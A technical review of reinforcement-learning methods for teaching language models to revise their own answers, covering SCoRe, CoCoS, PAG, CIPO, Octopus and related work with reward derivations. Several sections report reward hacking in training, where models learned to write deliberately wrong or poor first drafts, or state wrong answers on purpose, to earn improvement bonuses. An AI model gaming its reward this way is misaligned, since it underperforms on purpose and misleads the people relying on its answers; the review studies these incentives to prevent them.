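Kumar and colleagues wanted a model to learn from its own data alone and to be judged on a single revision without a vote. They first tried ordinary reinforcement learning on Gemini 1.5 Flash, rewarding and updating only the second attempt. Both attempts improved together, so the gap between draft and revision stayed the same, although one would expect it to widen. The model also soon changed its answer less and less often.

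Their explanation is that two strategies look equally good on the training problems. The model can learn to correct its draft, or it can learn to give its best answer at once and then leave it alone. If only the revision earns reward, both strategies earn 1 on a problem the model has mastered. If both attempts earn reward, answering at once is strictly better. A model that always answers its training problems correctly at once never sees a wrong draft, so the objective doesn't determine what it does with one. New problems produce wrong drafts, which the first strategy tries to correct and the second leaves unchanged.

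This argument applies to a model that has mastered its training problems, but Gemini's accuracy on them was only around 50–60% in these runs. Correcting the many remaining wrong drafts would have earned more reward, so tied optima can't fully explain the collapse.

Before this training, Gemini spoiled far more answers than it fixed, which suggests a simpler cause. A model that can adjust how often it changes its answer, but can't yet tell when it should, gets more reward by changing it less often. Once it rarely changes an answer, it produces few successful corrections for the training to reinforce. This is a failure of the training claim, because a better policy exists but training moves the model away from it.

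Kumar and colleagues compare the collapse to a known problem in *meta-learning*, where a network trains on many small tasks, each with a few worked examples, so that it can learn new tasks from their examples. If the network can memorise the solution to every training task, it learns to ignore the examples and then fails on new tasks. The draft corresponds to the worked examples. The comparison is helpful but a bit loose, because worked examples contain information about the task that the network can't get anywhere else, while a draft contains only work that the model could in principle redo.

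### Stage I: hold the draft still and train the revision

SCoRe's first stage blocks the easy route, which is to improve the revision by improving the draft and copying it. It rewards only the revision and charges the model for changing its drafts:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[r(y_2,y^*)-\beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL term, weighted by $\beta_2$, applies only to the draft. Kumar and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for programming. A much weaker penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, applies to both attempts throughout training.

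If the policy could choose its drafts and revisions independently, the optimum would be drafts that follow the starting model exactly and revisions that are always right, whatever the draft said. Copying the draft can't achieve this, because nearly half of the starting model's drafts are wrong. In practice, too, Stage I widened the gap between the attempts and kept the model proposing new answers.

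But a model could also reach this optimum by ignoring its draft and solving the problem properly the second time. Stage I rules out copying without requiring the model to find its mistake, much as random pairing does in supervised training. The trained model's behaviour suggests that it does use the draft. Kumar and colleagues describe revisions that repeat the correct parts of a solution and rewrite the faulty ones, often showing calculations in more steps. The trained model also kept nearly all its correct answers on MATH. Neither observation is conclusive, since a model that solves a problem twice may well repeat correct steps and answers. Giving the model an irrelevant draft would test this more directly.

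### Stage II: reward both attempts and add a bonus

A model that deliberately keeps its first answers at the old standard isn't much use, so Stage II trains both attempts. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards of the draft and the revision. The objective is their sum, minus the weak KL penalty on each attempt, plus a bonus for the revision:

$$b=\alpha\,(r_2-r_1)$$

Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1 and used 10, so the bonus is $+10$ when the model fixes a wrong answer, $-10$ when it makes a right one wrong, and zero when correctness doesn't change. They intended the bonus to favor correcting an answer over copying it. In some runs they also had the model revise drafts written by the original model, which gives it a wider range of mistakes to work on.

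Rewarding only improvement would encourage the model to write wrong drafts deliberately. The bonus may do the same, depending on which words in the output get credit for it.

### What the bonus does to the optimum

What follows is a calculation from the published objective and not a result that Kumar and colleagues report. Leaving out the KL penalty, the total reward for both attempts is

$$r_1+r_2+\alpha(r_2-r_1)=(1-\alpha)\,r_1+(1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

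With $\alpha=10$ this is $-9r_1+11r_2$. The table shows the total for each outcome, and how SCoRe actually divides it between the two attempts.

| Draft → revision | Total | Credited to the draft | Credited to the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong → right | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Right → wrong | −9 | 1 | −10 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose training credited the draft with the total reward from both attempts, as reinforcement learning normally does when an early action affects later rewards. The best policy would then be to write a wrong draft and fix it, for a total of 11 instead of 2.

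A model that is bad at fixing mistakes couldn't exploit this so easily. A right draft leads to an expected total of $(1-\alpha)+(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{CL}$, and a wrong one to $(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{CS}$, where CL and CS are again the rates of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. The right draft comes out ahead only if

$$\mathrm{CL}-\mathrm{CS}>\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+1}$$

For $\alpha=10$ the threshold is 0.82. Untrained Gemini had a difference of 0.60 on MATH, so this kind of credit would have pushed it towards wrong drafts from the start. The trained model's difference was 0.83, just above the threshold, and would have fallen below it if the model had been slightly better at fixing mistakes.

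SCoRe avoids the problem by crediting each attempt with only its own immediate reward, as an appendix to the paper explains. This amounts to a discount factor of zero. The words of the draft are credited only with $r_1$, and the bonus applies only to the words of the revision. A wrong draft therefore gets no reward, however good the revision is.

For the revision, the draft is already fixed, and so is $r_1$. The revision's score is $(1+\alpha)r_2-\alpha r_1$, and the second term is a constant that no choice of revision can alter. The best revision is the same with or without it. In REINFORCE, such a constant is known as a *baseline*, and it drops out of the average update:

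$$\mathbb{E}_{y_2}\big[\alpha r_1\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,p)\big]=\alpha r_1\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_2}\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1,p)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to one. So on average, SCoRe's bonus only multiplies the revision's reward by 11. After a right draft, a right revision scores 1 and a wrong one $-10$. After a wrong draft, the scores are 11 and 0. The difference is 11 in both cases, so spoiling a right answer loses as much reward as failing to fix a wrong one.

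The factor of 11 matters because the same network writes both attempts. When their gradients conflict, a larger weight on the revision makes its gradient more likely to determine the direction of the update. The larger weight also weakens the KL penalty on the revision relative to the reward.

The subtracted baseline can also help by reducing noise in the updates, which slows training in practice because the number of samples is limited. The algorithm here already compares each sample's score with the average over other samples. On a problem where the model matches its average rates after training (58.6% right then right, 5.8% wrong then right, 1.4% right then wrong, and 34.2% wrong both times), a revision score of $11r_2$ alone would have a variance of about 28. Subtracting $10r_1$ reduces this to about 8. Samples that stay right or stay wrong then get scores close to the average, and most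 of the training signal comes from the few in which the revision fixed a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

None of this removes the collapsed policy from the optima. A model that answers every training problem correctly on the first attempt and then copies its answer still gets the highest reward available for each attempt. The bonus can change the course and speed of training, but it can't make correction the better strategy for a model that has mastered its training problems. SCoRe is therefore justified by experiments rather than by the optimum of its objective.

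### The comparison with potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*, and it has a history of going wrong. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a 1998 case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting the reward on each lap.

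Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pay the learner for moving from $s$ to $s'$ according to

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Every policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may lead to a worse policy. For the cyclist, the rule means charging as much for riding away from the goal as it pays for riding towards it, so that a full circle earns nothing.

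SCoRe's bonus looks like a difference of potentials, where the potential is $\alpha$ times the correctness of the latest answer. With no discounting ($\gamma=1$), the theorem also requires the potential to be zero once the episode has ended. SCoRe leaves out the term that would bring it back to zero, which is $-\alpha$ times the correctness of the second answer.

| Step | Potential-based shaping | SCoRe's bonus |
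|---|---|---|
| The model writes the draft | $+\alpha r_1$ | 0 |
| The model writes the revision | $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ | $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ |
| The episode ends | $-\alpha r_2$ | 0 |
| Total | 0 | $\alpha(r_2-r_1)$ |

Omitting the draft's $+\alpha r_1$ term matters more. That term would credit a correct draft with its share of the potential immediately, so a model couldn't gain by starting with a worse draft. Restoring only this term makes the total reward $r_1+(1+\alpha)r_2$, which never penalises a correct draft. Omitting the final $-\alpha r_2$ does less harm because it only gives the revision more weight than the draft.

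SCoRe uses a discount factor of $\gamma=0$, so the formula for $F$ reduces to $-\Phi(s)$ and the only shaping term is $-\alpha r_1$ on the revision. This term is the baseline from the calculation above, and the rest of the bonus rescales the revision's reward. Both the theorem and the direct calculation show that the bonus is harmless under SCoRe's credit assignment but unsafe under the usual kind.

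Shaping can still speed up learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping has the same effect on every update as starting from estimates that already include the potential. SCoRe keeps no such estimates, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly, but the idea that shaping gives learning a head start does. Klassen notes that learning is easiest when the potential equals the best reward obtainable from each state. At the trained model's rates, the revision's expected reward, multiplied by 11, is 10.7 after a right draft and 1.6 after a wrong one. The bonus approximates these values fairly well with 10 and 0.

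Kumar and colleagues also tried $\alpha=1$ with a discount factor of 0.8, which credits the draft with part of the revision's reward. The model collapsed as before. The draft's credit in this setting is $0.2r_1+1.6r_2$, so a correct draft is still rewarded and the model has no incentive to make deliberate mistakes. With $\alpha=10$ the credit would have been $-7r_1+8.8r_2$, which penalizes a correct draft.

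### Results on Gemini and Gemma

The experiments date from 2024 and used models that Google has since replaced. On MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash trained with SCoRe scored 60.0% on its first attempts and 64.4% on its revisions, and revision made no correct answers wrong on the two easiest levels of problems. The programming experiments trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and tested it on HumanEval. After training, revision raised its HumanEval accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%, compared with 53.7% to 56.7% before training.

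On MATH, the trained model improved mainly by learning not to change right answers to wrong ones. On HumanEval, it improved mainly by fixing more wrong programs. The share it fixed rose from 17% to 32%, while the share of right programs it broke fell only from 9% to 6%. Its first attempts at HumanEval did not improve, so the entire gain came from better revision.

Kumar and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method, using MATH.

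| Version | Draft (%) | Revision (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Ordinary training on single answers | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| Supervised learning on filtered traces in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No fresh drafts from the model in training | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

Using fresh drafts increased the gain from revision the most, which fits the earlier evidence on distribution shift. Stage I and the bonus each seem to help, but the evidence for them is weaker. Without Stage I, the model got 15 fewer revisions right out of 500, and without the bonus, 9 fewer. Removing the bonus removes both the larger weight on revisions and the baseline, so this test can't show which of them matters. Multiplying the revision's reward by 11 without the baseline would help separate their effects.

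The second row is a stricter baseline for the whole method. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached 61.8% with one response, and SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher with two.

A separate experiment addresses the comparison claim, that revising beats spending the same effort on fresh answers. With a budget of 32 responses per problem, a majority vote over 32 fresh answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while writing 16 answers, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5. This is good evidence for trained revision, and a much better result than prompted methods achieved in tests on small models. However, counting responses leaves out the compute used to read the drafts, and a vote among answers from the model trained on single answers would have been a stronger baseline, because that model's first attempts were slightly better.

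Kumar and colleagues trained the MATH model for only one round of revision, but they also had it make ten attempts in a row. Accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off. The two-state formula with constant rates predicts 76% after five revisions, which is far too high. Kumar and colleagues suspect that later drafts look less and less like the ones in training. The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to fix.

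For the open 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, they did train a second revision. They split Stage I into two steps, training the second attempt with the first held fixed, then the third with the first two held fixed. The table gives accuracy on MATH.

| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt (%) | Second (%) | Third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| After training the second attempt | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
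| After training the third attempt | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| After Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Each stage improved the attempt it targeted. However, Stage II raised the first attempt by 6.4 points and the last by only 0.8, so the gain from revising shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0. The final model is better for users because they get a good answer straight away, but Stage II undid most of Stage I's progress in teaching correction, even with the bonus. This would be expected if answering at once is still among the best strategies under the bonus. On MathOdyssey, a harder set of problems, the gain from revising did not shrink, though. It was 1.8 points both before and after Stage II.

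### Collapse in small models

Stage I can fail outright. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming tasks. The KL penalty on the draft, which should have stayed small, grew without limit, and the reward fell to zero. Another small model collapsed in the same way.

Cho and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's tendency to repeat its draft with little change. Among cases where the second answer was wrong, Qwen's two answers were almost identical 93% of the time, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. If the two answers are nearly the same, a penalty that discourages changes to the draft also discourages changes to the revision, while the reward pushes the revision to change. To test this, they first fine-tuned Qwen on its own drafts followed by Gemini's revisions, so that it learned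 to write a different second answer. Stage I then ran without collapsing, even with $\beta_2=0.25$. Removing the penalty on the draft also prevented the collapse.

The explanation is plausible, but fine-tuning on Gemini's revisions also taught Qwen to write better programs, which could have stabilised training by itself. Model size alone isn't the cause, since Stage I worked on Gemma 2 2B.

Their remedy, CoCoS, drops Stage I and the special penalty, and trains both attempts together on one score:

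$$R=\gamma r_1+(r_2-r_1)=r_2-(1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

Here $\gamma$ sets how much the first answer counts, rather than discounting future rewards. Each $r$ is the fraction of tests that the program passes, so a partial repair receives some reward. Unlike SCoRe, CoCoS credits the full score to the words of both attempts, so it directly tests the danger of rewarding improvement.

The earlier calculation, simplified to programs that either pass or fail, predicts that training favours correct drafts only if $\mathrm{CL}-\mathrm{CS}>1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0$ the difference would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so training should always favour wrong drafts. Cho and colleagues did observe that the model often learned to lower its first score at this setting. At $\gamma=1$ only the revision counts, and the two answers became tightly coupled, as in Gemini's collapse. Cho and colleagues therefore chose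 $\gamma=0.5$.

With that setting, Qwen's accuracy on MBPP rose from 45.0% to 54.2% on revision. It fixed wrong programs on 11.0% of the problems and broke right ones on 1.8%. The gain from revision is more impressive than the accuracy of the first answers. The model that training started from scored only 9.0%, but the original Qwen scored 43.8% when its prompt included three worked examples. Some of the repairs are shallow, though. In one published case, the revision only corrected the name of a function in a program that was otherwise sound.

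The gains varied by model. Revision added 12.2 points for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on MBPP but only 2.2 for Llama 3.2 1B, whose first answers had improved far more. On HumanEval, Qwen gained 3.0 points.

CoCoS reduces but does not remove the incentive to write a wrong first draft. At $\gamma=0.5$, a wrong draft followed by a right revision scores 1, while two right answers score 0.5. The reward still favoured right first answers for Qwen because the model wasn't very good at correction, with a CL of 0.96 and a CS of 0.20, a difference of 0.76. If CS rose above about 0.46 with CL unchanged, the same reward would favour wrong first answers.

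## Whether outcome reward alone teaches revision, and what added terms do

A reasoning model writes its draft, its checks and any revision in one response, and developers often reward only the final answer. If this *outcome reward* already teaches a model to check its work and backtrack, a separate training term for self-correction may be unnecessary.

### Why outcome reward can favour revision

Suppose a model has reached a candidate answer that is right with probability $q$. In the two-state model, reconsidering the answer raises the expected reward only if $q is below a limit set by CL, the rate at which the model keeps right answers, and CS, the rate at which it fixes wrong ones. Outcome reward therefore favours reconsidering doubtful answers and keeping more certain ones. A model can make this choice when it writes one long response, but not when it is instructed to revise every answer.

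Outcome reward also gives a model no incentive to make mistakes on purpose. Training credits the whole response with the final reward, so the expected reward is CL for a correct draft and CS, which is normally lower, for a wrong one.

There are two weaknesses. A check that changes nothing earns exactly as much as stopping, so the reward doesn't discourage pointless checking. And training can reinforce only the corrections that a model actually makes. GRPO, the usual algorithm, draws a group of responses to the same problem and weights each one by its *advantage*:

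$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)}$$

If no response in the group turns a wrong answer into a right one, the update contains no example of how to do it.

Such examples can be very rare. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, added the word "Wait" to the responses of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that answers questions about images. The model then corrected 0.3% of its answers and spoiled 0.2%. In a training run whose prompt encouraged self-correction, the share of responses with a successful correction stayed below 1%. At 0.3%, a group of 16 responses has about a 5% chance of containing even one. (These figures leave out mistakes that a model repairs before it first states an answer.)

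### What outcome reward has taught models so far

The best-known evidence for outcome reward is DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that behaviours such as self-verification emerged while models of this kind were trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers. But this checking may not fix many mistakes. Kang and colleagues cite a pilot study of R1-style training that found much of the reflection to be superficial. The behaviour may also predate such training, since Llama 3.3 70B could already recover from a fair number of planted errors without any training in long reasoning.

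They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion one, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The reflection figures slightly understate the improvement in correction, because better first answers leave fewer mistakes to fix. Both models had already been trained on reasoning traces, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether outcome reward can teach revision to a model that doesn't already do it.

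Reflection in the training data may help a model in a different way, by improving its first answers. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and fine-tuned models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, even though they saw only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Kang and colleagues suggest that repeated checks show the model several ways of solving the same problem.

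Late checks still have some value. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens but lost 3.8 points of accuracy on average, and 5.8 on AIME 2025. The models they studied also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, as one might expect from a reward that doesn't penalize checking.

Thinking longer doesn't reliably improve a model's answers either. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the traces of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at words such as "Wait" and forced the model to answer after each piece. Accuracy rose steadily in traces with 6 to 10 pieces, but not in traces with 41 to 45, where it sometimes fell. A majority vote over several answers forced early in the trace did better than letting the model keep thinking. But this model had learned to reason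 by imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces, so the result is only indirect evidence about outcome reward.

Ding and colleagues tested outcome reward more directly. They taught a model to write a complete answer, a marker and a second complete answer, then rewarded only the second answer. The two answers stayed almost equally accurate throughout training. But this format requires a second answer every time, and outcome reward has worked better on models that first learned to judge whether they need one.

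### Rewarding verdicts as well as answers

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to alternate between solving a problem and judging the solution. The model tries again after a verdict of "incorrect" and stops after "correct". Training began with 3,000 to 4,600 supervised examples per model. Each example contained up to three of the model's own wrong solutions and a correct one, with a verdict after each. The loss covered only the verdicts and the last solution, so the model didn't learn to imitate the wrong solutions.

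Reinforcement learning followed, in two versions. The first gave an outcome reward of $+1$ or $-1$ for the last solution. The second rewarded every solution $s_j$ and every verdict $v_j$:

$$R(s_j)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }s_j\text{ is right}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R(v_j)=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }v_j\text{ judges }s_j\text{ correctly}\\-1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This version compares each step only with steps preceded by the same record of successes and failures. It therefore compares a second attempt after a failure with other such attempts, not with first attempts at easier problems.

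The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Original | After supervised stage | Then step rewards | Then outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.0 | 62.4 |

Outcome reward did about as well as step rewards, or better. The last gap is tiny, since one extra right answer on the smaller of the set's two school competitions, which has at most 40 problems, moves the average by at least 0.36 points. Both versions also made Qwen2.5-Math-7B fix more of its wrong first answers and change fewer right ones to wrong. So outcome reward can strengthen correction in a model that already has a usable way of deciding when to try again. How much the verdicts add is less clear, because the models trained without them used different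 data.

Ma and colleagues also compared checking an answer by solving the problem again with examining the answer without re-solving the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solving again recognised 91% of right first answers and 57% of wrong ones, while examining recognised 83% and 68%. Solving again was more accurate overall, but the gain from retrying depends on the difference between the rates of accepting right and wrong answers. That difference is 0.48 for solving again and 0.51 for examining. For Qwen2-7B, it is 0.58 for solving again and 0.46 for examining. Ma and colleagues chose examining for all three models.

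Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, dropped the supervised stage and trained ordinary chat models directly on the sum of both kinds of reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i r(y_i,y^*)+\sum_j r_v(v_j)\Big]$$

$r_v$ is 1 if the verdict is accurate and 0 otherwise. The model revises only if it judges its draft wrong, and in most experiments it can revise at most once. This selective revision does the most to prevent behaviour collapse. When Jiang and colleagues kept the verdicts but made the model revise every time, it soon stopped changing its answers.

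In Jiang and colleagues' method, as in SCoRe, each answer and each verdict receives only its own reward. When they let later rewards count towards earlier steps, the model learned to call every answer wrong. A short calculation that omits the improvement bonus they borrowed from SCoRe shows why. Suppose the draft is right with probability $q$ and a revision would be right with probability $e$. A verdict of "correct" earns $q$ on average. A verdict of "wrong" earns $1-q$ on average and leads to a revision, which adds $e$, so its expected reward is higher whenever $q<(1+e)/2$. With $e=0.6$, the model gets more reward on average by rejecting a draft even when it has a 79% chance of being right.

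The next table shows accuracy before and after revision. The first two columns are for MATH-500 and the third is an average over four benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 61.6 → 62.4 | 32.4 → 32.4 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Two answers, always revising | 62.1 → 64.0 | 33.3 → 35.4 | 35.8 → 36.9 |
| SCoRe, as reimplemented by Jiang and colleagues | 61.9 → 63.9 | 32.0 → 35.2 | 34.8 → 37.4 |
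| PAG | 62.2 → 65.2 | 35.1 → 36.7 | 36.3 → 38.3 |

PAG had the best final accuracy in every column. For the two larger models, though, revision raised accuracy less than it did under SCoRe, and PAG's final accuracy was higher because its first answers were better. Learning to judge answers may have helped these models solve problems.

Poor judgement of its own answers no longer seems to be the main limit for the smallest model. After training, it accepted 91.2% of its right answers and rejected 65.8% of its wrong ones. If its new attempts after a rejection were right as often as its first attempts are overall, revision would add about 13 points. It added only 3, presumably because the model makes most of its mistakes on problems it rarely solves.

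The improvement bonus alone barely changed this model's final accuracy (64.7% without it, 64.4% with it). When Jiang and colleagues also scaled the rewards for verdicts and answers separately, accuracy reached 65.2%. This fits the earlier calculation that such a bonus mainly gives revisions more weight in the update, but differences this small are weak evidence.

With PAG, a vote over eight drafts, each revised if the model rejected it, also beat a vote over 64 fresh answers. That comparison doesn't count the text of the verdicts, but the difference in the number of answers is large.

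### Turning failed attempts into new problems

PAG still depends on the model to reject its own drafts before it can practise revising them. Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, instead take attempts that the checker has already marked and put them into new prompts. Their method, CIPO, runs GRPO on the original problems $x$ and, at the same time, on problems followed by an earlier attempt $y_c$:

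$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[A\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y_c}\big[A'\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x,y_c)\big]$$

Ordinary GRPO penalises every failed response to a problem equally, whether it contains one mistake or makes no sense. CIPO can distinguish these failures because a model is more likely to repair the first kind than the second. The method relies on the assumption that what the model learns from repairs carries over to its first answers, since the same network writes both.

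Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, with one answer per problem and no revision. The model scored 46.8% before training, 59.8% after GRPO and 64.4% after CIPO. GRPO scored 59.7% with twice as many problems per batch and 61.1% with twice as many responses per problem. Neither change closed the gap with CIPO, so extra sampling is unlikely to explain it. On a separate benchmark, the model corrected 75.4% of faulty mathematics solutions after CIPO and 70.7% after GRPO. The benchmark supplies these solutions, so the test doesn't measure how well the model revises its own drafts.

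Some of the attempts in the prompts are right, and the model has to learn to leave those alone. CIPO raises the share of right attempts when the model starts to spoil them, and it adds a penalty:

$$R=r(y',y^*)-\lambda_{\text{risk}}\cdot\mathbb{1}[\,y_c\text{ right and }y'\text{ wrong}\,]$$

Without the penalty, average accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO. The published formulas make this drop hard to explain. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and here the prompt includes the earlier attempt. When that attempt is right, a right response scores 1 and a wrong one scores $-\lambda_{\text{risk}}$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0, whatever the size of $\lambda_{\text{risk}}$. Either the training code scales rewards differently, or the drop has another cause.

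The other ablations also warrant some caution. Replacing fresh attempts with ones collected before training lowered performance by 3.9 points, which is consistent with the earlier evidence on distribution shift. But removing any one of four components lowered it by between 3.4 and 7.0 points, while the whole method gained only 4.6 over GRPO. The components may depend heavily on one another, or results may vary a lot between runs.

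### Recombining drafts and revisions

Ding and colleagues' method, Octopus, makes corrections more common in the training data by recombining sampled responses. It samples eight responses to a problem, each with a draft, a marker and a revision, and then pairs every draft with every revision, which gives 64 combinations. Suppose six of the eight responses are right both before and after the marker, and two are wrong both times. None of the eight contains a correction, but recombination produces $2\times6=12$ pairs in which a right revision follows a wrong draft. Octopus trains on the original eight responses and eight of the new pairs, choosing wrong-to-right pairs first and balancing successes against failures.

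As with random pairing in supervised learning, a model can get the reward on these pairs by ignoring the draft and solving the problem from scratch.

Before adding recombination, Ding and colleagues tried the reward $r_2-r_1/4$, which gives 1 for fixing a wrong answer, 0.75 for two right answers, 0 for two wrong ones and $-0.25$ for changing a right answer to a wrong one. Because both answers were part of a single response, the reward also reinforced the draft, and a wrong draft followed by a right revision earned a higher reward than two right answers. After about 200 training steps, the model began to reason correctly but state a wrong answer, which it then corrected. A low CS normally protects against this incentive, but a model that has already derived the right answer can correct the wrong one every time.

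Octopus avoids the problem by restricting when the draft receives credit. The first stage trains the model only on its revisions, and a KL penalty keeps its drafts close to the starting model's, much as in SCoRe. In the second stage, the draft receives credit only if it and the revision are both right or both wrong.

| Version | Average accuracy over seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Octopus | 71.7 |
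| Without the first stage | 69.8 |
| With pairs recombined at random | 68.6 |
| Without recombination | 67.4 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 16 responses per problem | 70.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, 8 responses per problem | 66.6 |

Random recombination, the control, added only 1.2 points, so having more training examples explains little of the gain, and the choice of pairs explains the other 3.1. That choice both favours corrections and balances successes with failures, and the control can't separate the two effects. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is less controlled. Octopus took 28% less time per step than ordinary reinforcement learning with 16 responses, but it started from a model fine-tuned on revisions that a larger model wrote after being given the correct answer.

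### One draft, many revisions

Tang and colleagues sample a single draft and then a group of revisions of it. Their model, MM-ReCoder, writes code to reproduce a chart from an image, receives either the rendered chart or an error message, and revises the code. Because this feedback comes from outside the model, the results don't bear directly on intrinsic self-correction, but the training problem is much the same.

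With separate drafts, GRPO can reward good luck in the draft. A model that copies a draft worth 0.9 scores higher than one that improves a draft from 0.5 to 0.7, so training reinforces the copying. If both revisions start from the draft worth 0.5, the improvement wins. The advantage becomes

$$A_i=\frac{r(y_2^{(i)})-\mathrm{mean}_j\,r(y_2^{(j)})}{\mathrm{sd}_j\,r(y_2^{(j)})},\qquad \text{with every } y_2^{(i)} \text{ following the same } y_1$$

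and training updates only the revisions. Copying still wins if most changes make a draft worse. Tang and colleagues think that this is why other versions collapsed, since their model's revisions lowered the average score of working charts before reinforcement learning began.

The table compares versions on a chart benchmark. Scores are out of 100, and the last two columns are percentages of charts.

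| Training | Draft score | Revision score | Improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate drafts, reward for the revision | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4 | 46.9 |
| The same plus a bonus for improvement | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5 | 0.3 |
| The same plus the bonus and a reward for the draft | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2 | 55.6 |
| Shared draft | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4 | 16.8 |
| Shared draft, then separate drafts | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1 | 21.6 |

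The bonus trained the model to write very poor drafts, as the calculations for SCoRe and CoCoS predict when the draft gets part of the credit. Sharing a draft led to far more real revision than rewarding the revision alone. The last version also had the highest final score, but some of its lead may come from its second stage of training.

Revision added little to final quality, even with feedback from the rendered chart. A version of MM-ReCoder trained to answer only once scored 84.3. The full model scored 83.5 on its draft, 84.8 after one revision and 86.5 after three.

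### Rewarding progress during a long response

Other objectives reward the useful parts of a long trace without asking for a separate draft. Qu and colleagues divide a response into *episodes*, such as the stretches between one "Wait" and the next. Let $J_j$ be the probability of a right answer if the model has to stop and answer after $j$ episodes, and let $J_j^*$ be the same probability for the best possible policy. The *cumulative regret* is

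$$\sum_j\big(J_j^*-J_j\big)$$

which is small if the model gets close to a right answer early. Nobody knows the best policy, so Qu and colleagues add a bonus for *progress* to the outcome reward:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j\big(J_{j+1}-J_j\big)\Big]$$

They justify the replacement by analogy with a gambler choosing among slot machines and call it a surrogate for regret, but it is not a bound on regret. When progress is added up along one trace, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final probability minus the first. Suppose the probability starts at 20%. If it reaches 80% after one episode and stays there for two more, the total progress is 60 points. If it stays at 20% for two episodes and then jumps to 80%, the total is the same, but the regret is much larger.

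The push towards early progress must come from how training assigns credit. In Qu and colleagues' formula, each episode gets credit only for its own progress, measured from a context that an earlier version of the policy wrote. An episode that leaves the model no closer to the answer gets no bonus, even if it begins a plan that succeeds later. In the reinforcement learning version, half of the samples from a partial trace stop and answer at once, and the other half continue thinking. Comparing the two reinforces further thinking only if it does better than stopping.

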